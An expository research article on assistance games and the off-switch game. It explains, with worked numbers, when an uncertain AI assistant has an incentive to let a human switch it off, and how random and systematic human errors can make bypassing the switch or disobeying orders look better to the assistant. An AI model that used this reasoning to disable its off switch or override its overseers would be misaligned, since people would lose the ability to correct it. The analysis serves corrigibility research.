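# Systematic Human Bias and the Safety Incentives of Assistance Games

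## The assistance game and the off-switch result

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. It has two players, a human and an assistant. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. The assistant has to infer them, mainly from the human's actions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley presented the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has since built a broader proposal for controllable AI around it.

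The model's best-known result concerns shutdown. A system with a fixed goal generally has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off. An assistant that is unsure what the human wants can have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan was bad. This reasoning depends heavily on the human's judgment. If she presses the switch at the wrong moments, her action is misleading evidence, and people's mistakes are often systematic.

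### Who knows what

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. He argues that people can seldom write the objective down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue the faulty version anyway. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

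The assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. In the definition from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human and the assistant both act at each step, and the state of the world changes in response. A reward function assigns a number to each state and pair of actions, and it contains a parameter, θ, that represents the human's preferences. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. From then on, both see the state and each other's actions, and both try to maximise the same total of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The assistant has a belief about θ, meaning a probability for each value θ might take.

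In the assistance game, the assistant shares a person's reward function without sharing her desires. Its fixed goal is to maximise the reward for her, so evidence that she likes coffee is a reason to make her some. A system that copied her reward function after watching her in the morning would instead try to drink coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show how an assistant can learn a human's preferences by watching her act. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two items. The assistant moves second and can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The assistant starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. When it sees her make two staples, it rules out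 values above 1/3, which leaves an average of 1/6. Its best move is to act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples.

The assistant could learn about θ from the two staples only because it had a rule connecting θ to the human's choice. If it had instead assumed that she makes whatever is worth most immediately, two staples would have shown only that θ was below 1/2, for an average of 1/4. Such a rule is a model of the human, and using it to infer a reward function from behaviour is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. Everything the assistant learns about θ depends on its model of the human, and the model it uses in the example is correct by assumption.

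She also has a reason to adapt to being watched. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so on her own she would make two staples. But an assistant that sees her make two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one that sees her make one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. The shared reward is enough to produce this teaching, with no separate instruction to teach or to learn.

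Finding the best strategies for larger games is hard, and for about ten years nobody had an efficient learning method with a proven guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave one for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, the two players together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, provided the human also follows her half of the algorithm. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. In practical work, the test environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has around 10^400 possible reward parameters. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the 2016 work, described assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis. He thought that building the systems of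 the time as solvers of such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk.

Uncertainty about θ changes an assistant's behaviour only when the assistant can expect to learn more, for example from the human's next decision. As Russell points out, if no further evidence can ever arrive, the assistant can replace the possible values of θ with their average and behave exactly as if it were certain of that average.

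### One decision and a switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, cut the assistance game down to a single choice. The assistant has one action available. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

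- It can act at once, bypassing her. She gets U.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, and gets U, or presses the off switch, and gets 0.
- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.

Acting at once includes disabling the switch or keeping the human from stepping in by any other means. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) interpret the game more broadly, as a model of any situation in which a system can hand a decision to a human.

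How much reason does the assistant have to wait? Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U, and E for an average over the assistant's belief. Waiting is worth E[π(U)·U]. If the assistant doesn't ask, it will act when the average value E[U] is positive and switch itself off when it is negative, so its best option without asking is worth whichever is larger, E[U] or 0. The deference incentive, Δ, is the difference:

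Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

A positive Δ means that the assistant does better, by its own estimate, to let her decide.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a numerical example from Russell. Rob, an assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that the value is positive and Alice says yes, in which case it averages 30. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is 8 more than booking without asking, so Δ is 8.

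### Theorem 1

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume a rational human, meaning one who allows the action when U ≥ 0 and presses the switch when U < 0. Their Theorem 1 shows that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives (Δ ≥ 0), and is strictly better (Δ > 0) if the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

The proof splits the assistant's belief about U at zero. Let G be the probability that U is positive times the average of U in those cases, and let L be the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss in those cases. Acting at once is worth G − L, because it includes both the good and the bad cases. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because a rational human allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative.

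So waiting beats acting by L, and it beats switching off by G. The assistant has to compare it with the better of the two, which leaves the smaller margin:

Δ = min{G, L}

Neither G nor L can be negative, which gives the first part of the theorem. Both are positive when the belief assigns some probability to both positive and negative values, which gives the second. In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, and Δ is 8 as before.

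When the assistant leans towards acting, its incentive to ask, Δ, equals L, the expected harm that the human would prevent. An assistant nearly sure of its plan expects little harm, so it has little reason to ask. Neth gives the case of a hotel worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. The theorem still holds, but it would not take many wrong answers from Alice to cancel so small an advantage.

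A normal distribution (the bell curve) makes the pattern easier to follow. Suppose the assistant's belief about U has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5. The probability that U is positive is about 0.691, and the average of U in those cases is about 1.009, so waiting for a rational human is worth about 0.698. Δ is the difference, about 0.198. Seen from the other side, there is a 31% chance that the action is harmful, with an average harm of about 0.64, and 0.31 × 0.64 gives the same figure. Other beliefs give other values:

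| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Best option without asking | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (act) | 0.542 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 (act) | 0.698 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 (act) | 1.073 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 (act) | 2.008 | 0.008 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 (switch off) | 0.198 | 0.198 |

More uncertainty raises the incentive, and a mean further from zero in either direction lowers it.

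Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits the standard version to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell names Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson's 1931 work as forerunners. Evidence that changes nothing can be ignored without harm, and sometimes evidence will change a decision for the better. In the off-switch game, the human's answer is free evidence about whether U is above or below zero.

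Neth finds that the analogy is incomplete because Good's decision-maker still chooses for itself after seeing the evidence, while an assistant that defers must accept the human's decision. With a rational human this difference doesn't matter, because she chooses what the assistant would have chosen if it knew the sign of U. Once her answers may be wrong, the assistant can have good reason to learn her answer without having reason to obey it.

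### Certainty, lightning and missing information

The other half of the analysis covers an assistant that is certain of U. If it is sure that U is some particular positive number, acting yields U, while waiting yields U only if the human allows the action. Waiting can therefore at best tie with acting, and it ties only if she is sure to say yes. If the assistant is sure that U is negative, switching itself off yields 0, while waiting risks a mistaken yes. Corollary 1 follows from these two cases. When the assistant is certain of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with bypassing her. Any chance that she will err makes bypassing her look better to the assistant, whether or not it is right about U.

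Uncertainty about U gives the assistant no incentive to defer if the human's decision is unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning striking the switch. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p whatever its value, waiting is worth p times E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting immediately, so waiting can't beat the better of the two. With a mean of 0.5 and a human who decides by coin flip, Δ is −0.25, compared with 0.198 for the rational human. The assistant has a reason to allow shutdown only to the extent that the human pressing the switch is evidence that the action is bad.

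The theorem also assumes, among other things, that asking is free, that there is only one round and that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the last assumption. In one of its examples, a human wants some files deleted. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always waits for her approval, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. So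 even though the human reasons perfectly, the assistant bypasses her half the time under optimal play, because it can see something that she can't.

### The two conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the incentive to defer to the assistant's uncertainty about what the human prefers and to the assumption that she is effective at choosing in line with those preferences. Wängberg and colleagues similarly say that whether a system should defer depends on how sure it is of making the right decision itself and how sure it is that the human would make the right one if asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the human clearly can't be relied on to choose well, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

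Most humans in charge of AI systems will be neither toddlers nor perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by modeling a human who makes random errors, but fewer when more is at stake, and the incentive can survive these errors. Random errors are the easiest kind to handle, though, because they tend to cancel out over many observations. Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, listed the "sub rationality" of real humans among the things researchers still need to understand, and much of it is systematic. For example, someone who gives too much weight to the present will repeatedly reject worthwhile plans that require a sacrifice today. An assistant that assumes she is rational, apart from perhaps some random errors, will take each refusal as further evidence that she doesn't care about the future. Theorem 1 requires that her use of the switch track what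 is good for her, so it leaves open what happens to the incentive when her use consistently tracks something else.

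## What random error does to the incentive

The mildest way to relax Theorem 1's assumption of a rational human is to let her slip at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with a noisy-rational human, who picks better options more often than worse ones and makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. In the off-switch game she allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

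The noise level β has the same units as U. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time and an action worth 0.1 about 52% of the time. She also lets through an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. As β shrinks towards 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows she approaches a coin flip. With more than two options, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(value/β). (Many papers use β for the inverse quantity, so that a high β means little noise.)

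### Why this became the standard model

The formula is older than AI research on human preferences. The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in 1927, and Duncan Luce, in 1959, proposed models in which choice is inherently probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula differently in 1974. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) described his approach when he won the Nobel prize. McFadden assumed that people always choose what is best for them, but that the analyst cannot see part of each option's value to a person and treats that part as a random draw. If the draws are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice takes the exponential form above, and β is proportional to the spread of the draws.

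So one formula describes both an indecisive person and a crowd of decisive people about whom the analyst knows too little. An indecisive person's surprising choice is a mistake that an assistant might do well to override, but if the analyst only lacks information, the choice was right. The off-switch paper treats surprising choices as mistakes.

The model became accepted partly because it predicted well. In an article for ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalled using it to forecast ridership on San Francisco's BART rail system before the trains ran. He predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that his team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

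In AI, the formula solved a problem with inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrations. Early methods looked for a reward function that made the observed behaviour optimal, but real behaviour often isn't optimal under any sensible one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to find a probability distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of features such as motorways and left turns, and otherwise assumed as little as possible. In that distribution, a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. On trips held back for testing, the model's predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

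Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several groups with different motivations converged on the same model around that time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave it a general justification. If all you know about a person is how far she falls short of the best option on average, the noisy-rational distribution is the one that adds no further assumption, and a larger shortfall means a higher noise level. They also show that the model can cover many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrations, corrections and spoken instructions. Switching a robot off becomes a choice between the path it was on and the same path cut short.

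The model is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically use one fixed noise level for every person and comparison. They object that this treats all departures from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise, when many are systematic.

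### Theorem 2, term by term

Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper measures the deference incentive when the human can err. It assumes that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of the human's response, or how much more likely she becomes to allow the action when U rises slightly. Its average over the assistant's belief, E[π′(U)], measures how responsive she is to what is good for her. C is the event that she corrects the assistant, overriding what it would have done without asking her. A correction means pressing the switch if μ is positive and letting the action go ahead if μ is negative.

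The proof uses the fact that, for a normally distributed U and a smooth function f, the average of U·f(U) equals μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]. Setting f equal to π gives the value of waiting. When μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so the gain from waiting is σ²·E[π′(U)] minus μ times the probability that she presses the switch. When μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the gain is σ²·E[π′(U)] minus |μ| times the probability that she allows the action.

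The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if the human's corrections were unrelated to U. The first is what it gains because they do depend on U, and it equals the covariance between U and her probability of allowing the action. It is large when her answers track U closely and zero when she ignores U. If she is more likely on average to press the switch when the action is better, the first term is negative and waiting can't be optimal.

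The case from the last section, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, shows the two terms trading places as noise increases (figures are rounded):

| Noise level β | First term | Second term | Δ | Average U if she presses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 0.352 | 0.154 | 0.198 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.176 | 0.105 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.221 | −0.104 | 0.24 |
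| ∞ (coin flip) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The last column explains the sign of Δ. When a rational human presses the switch, the assistant's estimate of the action's value to her falls from 0.5 to −0.64, so it expects stopping to be better for her. At β = 2, her pressing is also evidence against the action, but the estimate falls only to 0.24. The assistant would still expect the action to do her good, so it prefers not to let her stop it.

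### Where the incentive disappears

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the boundary at which Δ reaches zero. For a noisy-rational human and a normal belief, it has an exact formula. The assistant defers when

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

When μ is positive, waiting differs from acting only when she presses the switch, so Δ is minus the average of U·(1 − π(U)). The probability that she presses, 1 − π(U), equals exp(−U/2β) times a function that is symmetric about U = 0. The normal belief equals exp(μU/σ²) times another symmetric function. The first exponential tilts the weight towards harmful actions, because she stops those more often, and the second tilts it towards good ones, because the assistant thinks those more likely. If 1/(2β) equals μ/σ², the two tilts cancel, so the good actions she wrongly stops exactly offset the harmful ones she rightly stops, and Δ is zero. With less noise, the first tilt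 is stronger and Δ is positive. The argument for a negative μ is symmetric.

For mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the boundary is β = 1, as in the table. Doubling the standard deviation raises the boundary to 4, and halving it lowers the boundary to 0.25, so an assistant that becomes twice as sure defers only if the human has at most a quarter of the noise. The exception is a mean of exactly zero, where the assistant has no initial leaning either way and defers to any noisy-rational human.

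The toddler alone in a self-driving car is far on the wrong side of this boundary. The car is nearly certain that driving on to preschool is right, so μ is large and σ is small, and the passenger's judgment is very noisy. Suppose μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The boundary is then β = 0.0625, and a passenger at that noise level would catch a plan that would leave her only 0.1 worse off about 83% of the time, which is more reliable than any toddler. Noise alone is enough to remove the incentive, even if the toddler has no bias, and in this case the car is right to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the problem is her limited reasoning, so the same argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

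Wängberg and colleagues object that neither normal beliefs nor noisy-rational humans are realistic in most cases. They calculate the assistant's best option from five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. The calculation fits a human whose chance of error doesn't depend on the stakes. It underestimates the value of waiting for a noisy-rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake.

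Their approach suits the hotel bookings of the last section, where Rob's belief was uniform. If Alice is equally reliable whatever the stakes, Rob does better by asking about the hotel worth between −40 and 60 to her as long as she answers correctly more than 69% of the time. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, she has to be right almost 99% of the time.

### Orders from a human who slips

The off-switch game is over after one decision, so the assistant can't learn how the human tends to behave. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction. In each round the human orders the assistant to take some action, and the assistant either carries out the order or does something else. As in any assistance game, the two share a reward that depends on θ, which here is a set of weights on the action's features. The assistant learns about θ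 from the human's orders. For most of the analysis, the paper assumes that one round has no effect on the next, so the assistant never has a reason to experiment.

Their Theorem 3 is that the optimal assistant obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, the only values of θ that remain possible are those under which every order so far was the best available. The current order is therefore also best on average over those values, and the assistant obeys. If she sometimes errs, the assistant's estimate of θ converges on the true value as orders accumulate, provided the assistant didn't rule that value out at the start. Eventually it can recognise a bad order as an error, and then it does better by disobeying.

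A small example shows how soon this can happen. Each morning a human orders coffee or tea, and the assistant knows that coffee is worth either 1 more or 1 less to her than tea. Her noise level is 1, so she orders her preferred drink 73% of the time. Each order for coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by about 2.7, and each order for tea divides them by the same factor. If the assistant starts at even odds and sees seven orders for coffee and three for tea, the odds reach about 55 to 1. When she orders tea on the eleventh morning, they drop to about 20 to 1, so the assistant brings her coffee instead.

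Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions, ten features and a noise level of 2. The assistant eventually earned more than a blindly obedient one would, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were optimal. With noisier humans, the assistant could gain more in the long run but took longer to do so, because each order carried less evidence. Learning θ from erratic orders therefore leads the assistant to ignore more of them. In the off-switch game, this learning would appear as a shrinking σ, which lowers the amount of noise the assistant will tolerate.

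Slips can even be informative. If a rational human always orders coffee, the assistant learns only that she prefers it. If a human who makes random errors orders it 73% of the time, an assistant that knows her noise level can also infer how strongly she prefers it. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that departures from rationality sometimes hinder reward inference and sometimes help it, when the learner knows the type and degree of irrationality.

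### Getting the noise level wrong

An assistant will rarely know β, and Theorem 5 of the same paper covers what happens when it assumes the wrong value. The effect depends on how the assistant estimates θ. If it uses maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed orders most probable, it takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes. The probability of an order depends only on the ratio θ/β, so if the true noise level is β₀ and the assistant assumes β′, its estimate is the one it would get using β₀, multiplied by β′/β₀. This scales every reward by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged.

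If the difference in value between coffee and tea in the coffee example no longer has to be exactly 1 in either direction, the assistant can estimate its size from the person's orders. After seven orders for coffee out of ten, it estimates that coffee is worth 0.85 more than tea if it assumes β = 1, and 1.69 more if it assumes β = 2. It brings coffee in both cases. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the method of Ziebart and colleagues works well in practice, since that method amounts to maximum likelihood with the noise level set to 1.

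The fully Bayesian assistant, which weighs the orders against its prior belief, lacks this protection. In the earlier version, where the difference is either 1 or −1, the assistant might start out thinking it 20 times more likely that she prefers tea. With an assumed noise level of 1, seven coffees and three teas shift the odds by a factor of 55, and it concludes that she prefers coffee. With an assumed level of 2, they shift the odds by a factor of only 7.4, and it keeps bringing tea. This sensitivity is awkward because the Bayesian assistant is optimal when its model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues take it as a reason to prefer approximations that depend less on an exact model.

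Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too little noise in human choices damaged reward inference much more than assuming too much. They tested this on simulated noisy-rational humans in small grid worlds, with a learner that averaged over its belief about the reward. They also prove that when the human makes a mistake, the probability the learner gives that mistake under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the learner assumes she is more rational. If she values coffee 1 higher than tea, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives a single order for tea a probability of 27%. At β = 0.1 the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one slip can be enough to convince the learner that she prefers tea. Assuming too much noise mostly makes the learner slow to reach conclusions.

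### How gracefully the result degrades

"Degrades gracefully" is a fair description of how the off-switch result responds to random error, but the phrase can refer to different facts, and each has a limit.

First, the incentive shrinks smoothly. Whatever the assistant's belief, the value of waiting falls steadily towards half the action's average value as β rises. The assistant's behaviour, however, changes abruptly. If its belief about the action's value has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, it leaves the switch alone at β = 0.99 and bypasses the human at β = 1.01. The human then loses her off switch, even though the assistant estimates almost no difference in value between the two options at that point.

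Repeated slips also average out. In the long run the assistant learns what a noisy-rational human wants, however erratic she is, provided that it considers θ possible and her slips are independent. This makes the assistant more confident, which is a reason to expect it to decide better and defer less.

Finally, under maximum likelihood, assuming the wrong noise level rescales the inferred reward without changing its sign. The error therefore doesn't change which action the assistant thinks is better, but it can change whether the assistant defers. If the human's true noise level is 0.5 and the assistant assumes 2, it will bypass her and earn 0.5 on average, when waiting would have earned 0.605. With the two levels swapped, it waits and earns 0.396, when acting would have earned 0.5.

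The last two facts hold because, under the formula, the human allows an action more than half the time exactly when it is good for her, whatever the noise level. Her mistakes weaken the evidence but never make it misleading on average.

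## Three systematic errors and the values they suggest

But a person makes some mistakes more often than not, and an assistant that learns from them can infer the opposite of what she wants.

### Errors that lean

Random error acts like noise added to an action's true value, U. The noise changes each time and makes a person overvalue the action as often as undervalue it.

A systematic bias is an error that leans the same way each time the same kind of situation arises. It adds a shift, S, that stays put from one occasion to the next, and she acts on

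V = U + S

From here on, "the observer" means an assistant that infers a reward function from her choices and assumes that she is noisy-rational. The observer estimates V but treats the result as U. More observations make the estimate more precise but no closer to U. If S has the same sign as U, or is smaller in magnitude, the observer gets the direction right and the size wrong. If S has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the observer concludes that something bad for her is good, or the reverse. Assuming the wrong noise level only scales V up or down, so it can't correct the sign.

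Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that repeated suboptimal actions mislead reward inference in general when the method treats errors only as noise. In the simulations from *Human irrationality*, observers that treated a biased human as noisy-rational could do worse than if they had ignored her behaviour and kept their initial beliefs.

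Ignorance is different from bias, at least when the ignorant person knows what she doesn't know. Suppose Alice can't find out whether a hotel's pool will be open, but she correctly estimates the probability that it will be. She will sometimes regret booking and sometimes regret not booking, but neither regret will be systematic. A person with a false belief will tend to err in the same direction, because she uses the same wrong number in every decision.

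An unusual taste shifts choices in a consistent direction, but it isn't an error. Someone who likes very bitter coffee will choose it reliably, and the observer is right to infer that it is good for her. But her choice alone doesn't distinguish her from someone who reliably picks what she will regret. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation can't settle which case it is, and that an assistant needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake. The examples below take U as given, but in practice someone has to justify it.

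### The evening snack

Present bias is the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give the standard formula for the value of a plan at the moment of choosing:

u₀ + w·(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

u₀ is the pleasure or displeasure of the present period, u₁ that of the next one, and so on. The discount factor δ is usually close to 1. The weight w is the present bias (economists mostly write it as β, but here β stands for noise). With w = 1, the person never changes her mind just because time has passed. With w below 1, everything in the future loses the same extra fraction of its value. Phelps and Pollak used the formula in 1968 for trade-offs between generations. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson studied the same kind of impatience in a single saver, who has a motive to restrict her own future choices.

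Suppose every evening a snack offers a woman 10 units of pleasure now and 15 units of harm later. Her δ is 1 and her w is 0.5. In the evening she halves only the harm, so the snack looks worth 10 − 7.5 = +2.5. That morning, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she halves both and gets 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. With no extra weight on the present, the value is 10 − 15 = −5. If −5 is the true value, the shift in the evening is +7.5, which is the half of the harm she leaves out.

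With a noise level of 2, her behaviour looks like this:

| Who decides, and when | Value she acts on | How often she says yes | Value the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, in the evening | +2.5 | 78% | +2.5 |
| Present-biased, the morning before | −2.5 | 22% | −2.5 |
| Noisy but unbiased | −5 | 8% | −5 |

The observer who watches her evenings settles on +2.5 and quickly becomes confident. If it starts out thinking +2.5 and −5 equally likely, and she eats the snack on eight evenings out of ten, the odds in favour of +2.5 become about 7 million to 1. An observer who sees only her morning plans infers a value with the right sign but half the true size. One who sees equal numbers of both and doesn't distinguish between them finds that she says yes half the time, and concludes that she doesn't care either way.

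The reversal happens only when the pleasure is between w times the later harm and the full later harm, which here means between 7.5 and 15. A weight of 0.5 is a strong bias. Ericson and Laibson report an experiment with real, tedious work in which Augenblick and Rabin estimated a weight of about 0.8. With a bias that weak, the sign flips only when the pleasure is nearly as large as the later harm. In this case the snack looks worth −2 in the evening, and she takes it 27% of the time. The observer then knows that the snack is bad for her but estimates the net harm at less than half its true size.

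Real snackers behave in roughly this way. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose one of six snacks, two healthy and four unhealthy, for delivery a week later. On the day, they let people choose again without warning. Among those who had recently eaten on both occasions, 26% picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% picked one on the day. Random choice would give 67%, so these people clearly preferred the healthy snacks in advance but showed almost no such preference on the day. Among people who were hungry on both occasions, the share rose from 78% to 92%, but it had less room to rise because it started higher.

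The gap between what people intend and what an observer would see is starker in retirement saving. Ericson and Laibson cite a study in which 68 of every 100 workers thought they saved too little. Of those, 24 planned to save more within two months, and 3 did so within four. An observer who had only the payroll records would conclude that nearly all of them were content with their savings rate. Forgetting may explain part of the gap, though, and it is a different error that needs a different remedy.

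*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses small simulated towns to show the effect on inference. A person walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Over three trips, she ends up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that allows only for noise infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a mistake. A model that allows for temptation slightly favours the café.

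Evans and colleagues also distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in, from sophisticated people, who do. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. An observer who doesn't know about temptation can explain the detour only as a mistake or a fondness for walking, so the bias can mislead the observer even when the walker doesn't give in.

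Most people seem to be closer to the naive type. In the study by Augenblick and Rabin, people's predictions of their own future choices fitted a weight near 1, as if they expected to have no present bias. Ericson and Laibson describe gym members who chose a flat fee that came to $17 per expected visit when they could have paid $10 each time they came. An observer would infer from the contract that these members value visits highly, but would infer the opposite from their attendance. The members are impatient, and they also mispredict their own behaviour.

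### A path that is more dangerous than she thinks

A person's false beliefs about how the world works mislead an observer even when the person has no trouble with self-control. Suppose a walker can reach a mountain hut by a cliff path or a forest path. Reaching the hut by the cliff path is worth 10 to her, and a fall is worth −20. The forest path is safe but slow, and worth 4. She thinks the chance of a fall is 5%, but it is really 30%.

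She estimates the cliff's value as 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, which is 4.5 more than the forest's. Its true value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is 3 less than the forest's. The shift is again +7.5.

Suppose the observer knows that the chance of falling is 30% and assumes that she knows it too. It also knows what the hut and the forest path are worth to her, and wants to learn how much she minds falling. Let x be the value she loses by falling. Because she prefers the cliff, the observer infers that 7 − 0.3x is more than 4, so x must be less than 10, though it is actually 20. The observer would conclude this whatever noise level it assumed, because she takes the cliff more than half the time.

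Using the exact frequency makes the estimate worse. With a noise level of 2, she takes the cliff on 90% of trips, which implies an advantage of 4.5 over the forest. Setting 3 − 0.3x equal to 4.5 gives x = −5, meaning that she enjoys falling. An observer with a reasonable prior would put x at zero instead. But it would then lead her along any path where the risk of a fall was below 60%, when by her own values the limit is 20%. It knows the danger better than she does, but it takes more risk than she would want because it has mistaken her ignorance of the danger for indifference to it.

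*Human irrationality* gives mathematical forms for several false beliefs of this kind. An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes good outcomes look more likely. With ω at about 0.07, a 30% risk of falling becomes 5%. A person under the illusion of control acts as though chance matters less than it does. The paper models this by raising every probability to a power n, and an n of about 3.5 also turns the 30% risk into 5%.

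The two walkers behave identically here, but they would differ on a path where a fall is 70% likely. The optimist would put the risk at about 22%, while the walker under the illusion of control would put it at about 95% and stay away. The optimist's error also depends on her values, since it is larger for outcomes she minds more. This makes it especially hard for an observer to learn her values from her decisions, which the error has already affected.

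Mistaken beliefs also distort what an observer infers about a person's values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions a person who steers a robotic arm without understanding how it moves. Her commands send the arm somewhere she didn't intend, and the robot misidentifies the object she was reaching for. In one of the towns built by Evans and colleagues, a person heads for a noodle shop that has closed. If the observer assumes she knows it has closed, it can't count the walk as evidence that she likes noodles.

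How long such an error lasts depends on feedback. A walker who falls on three trips in ten will soon stop believing the risk is 5%. False beliefs persist more easily when the harm is rare, arrives years later, or looks like bad luck. In these cases an observer is also least likely to detect the mistake from her behaviour.

### Two descriptions of one disease

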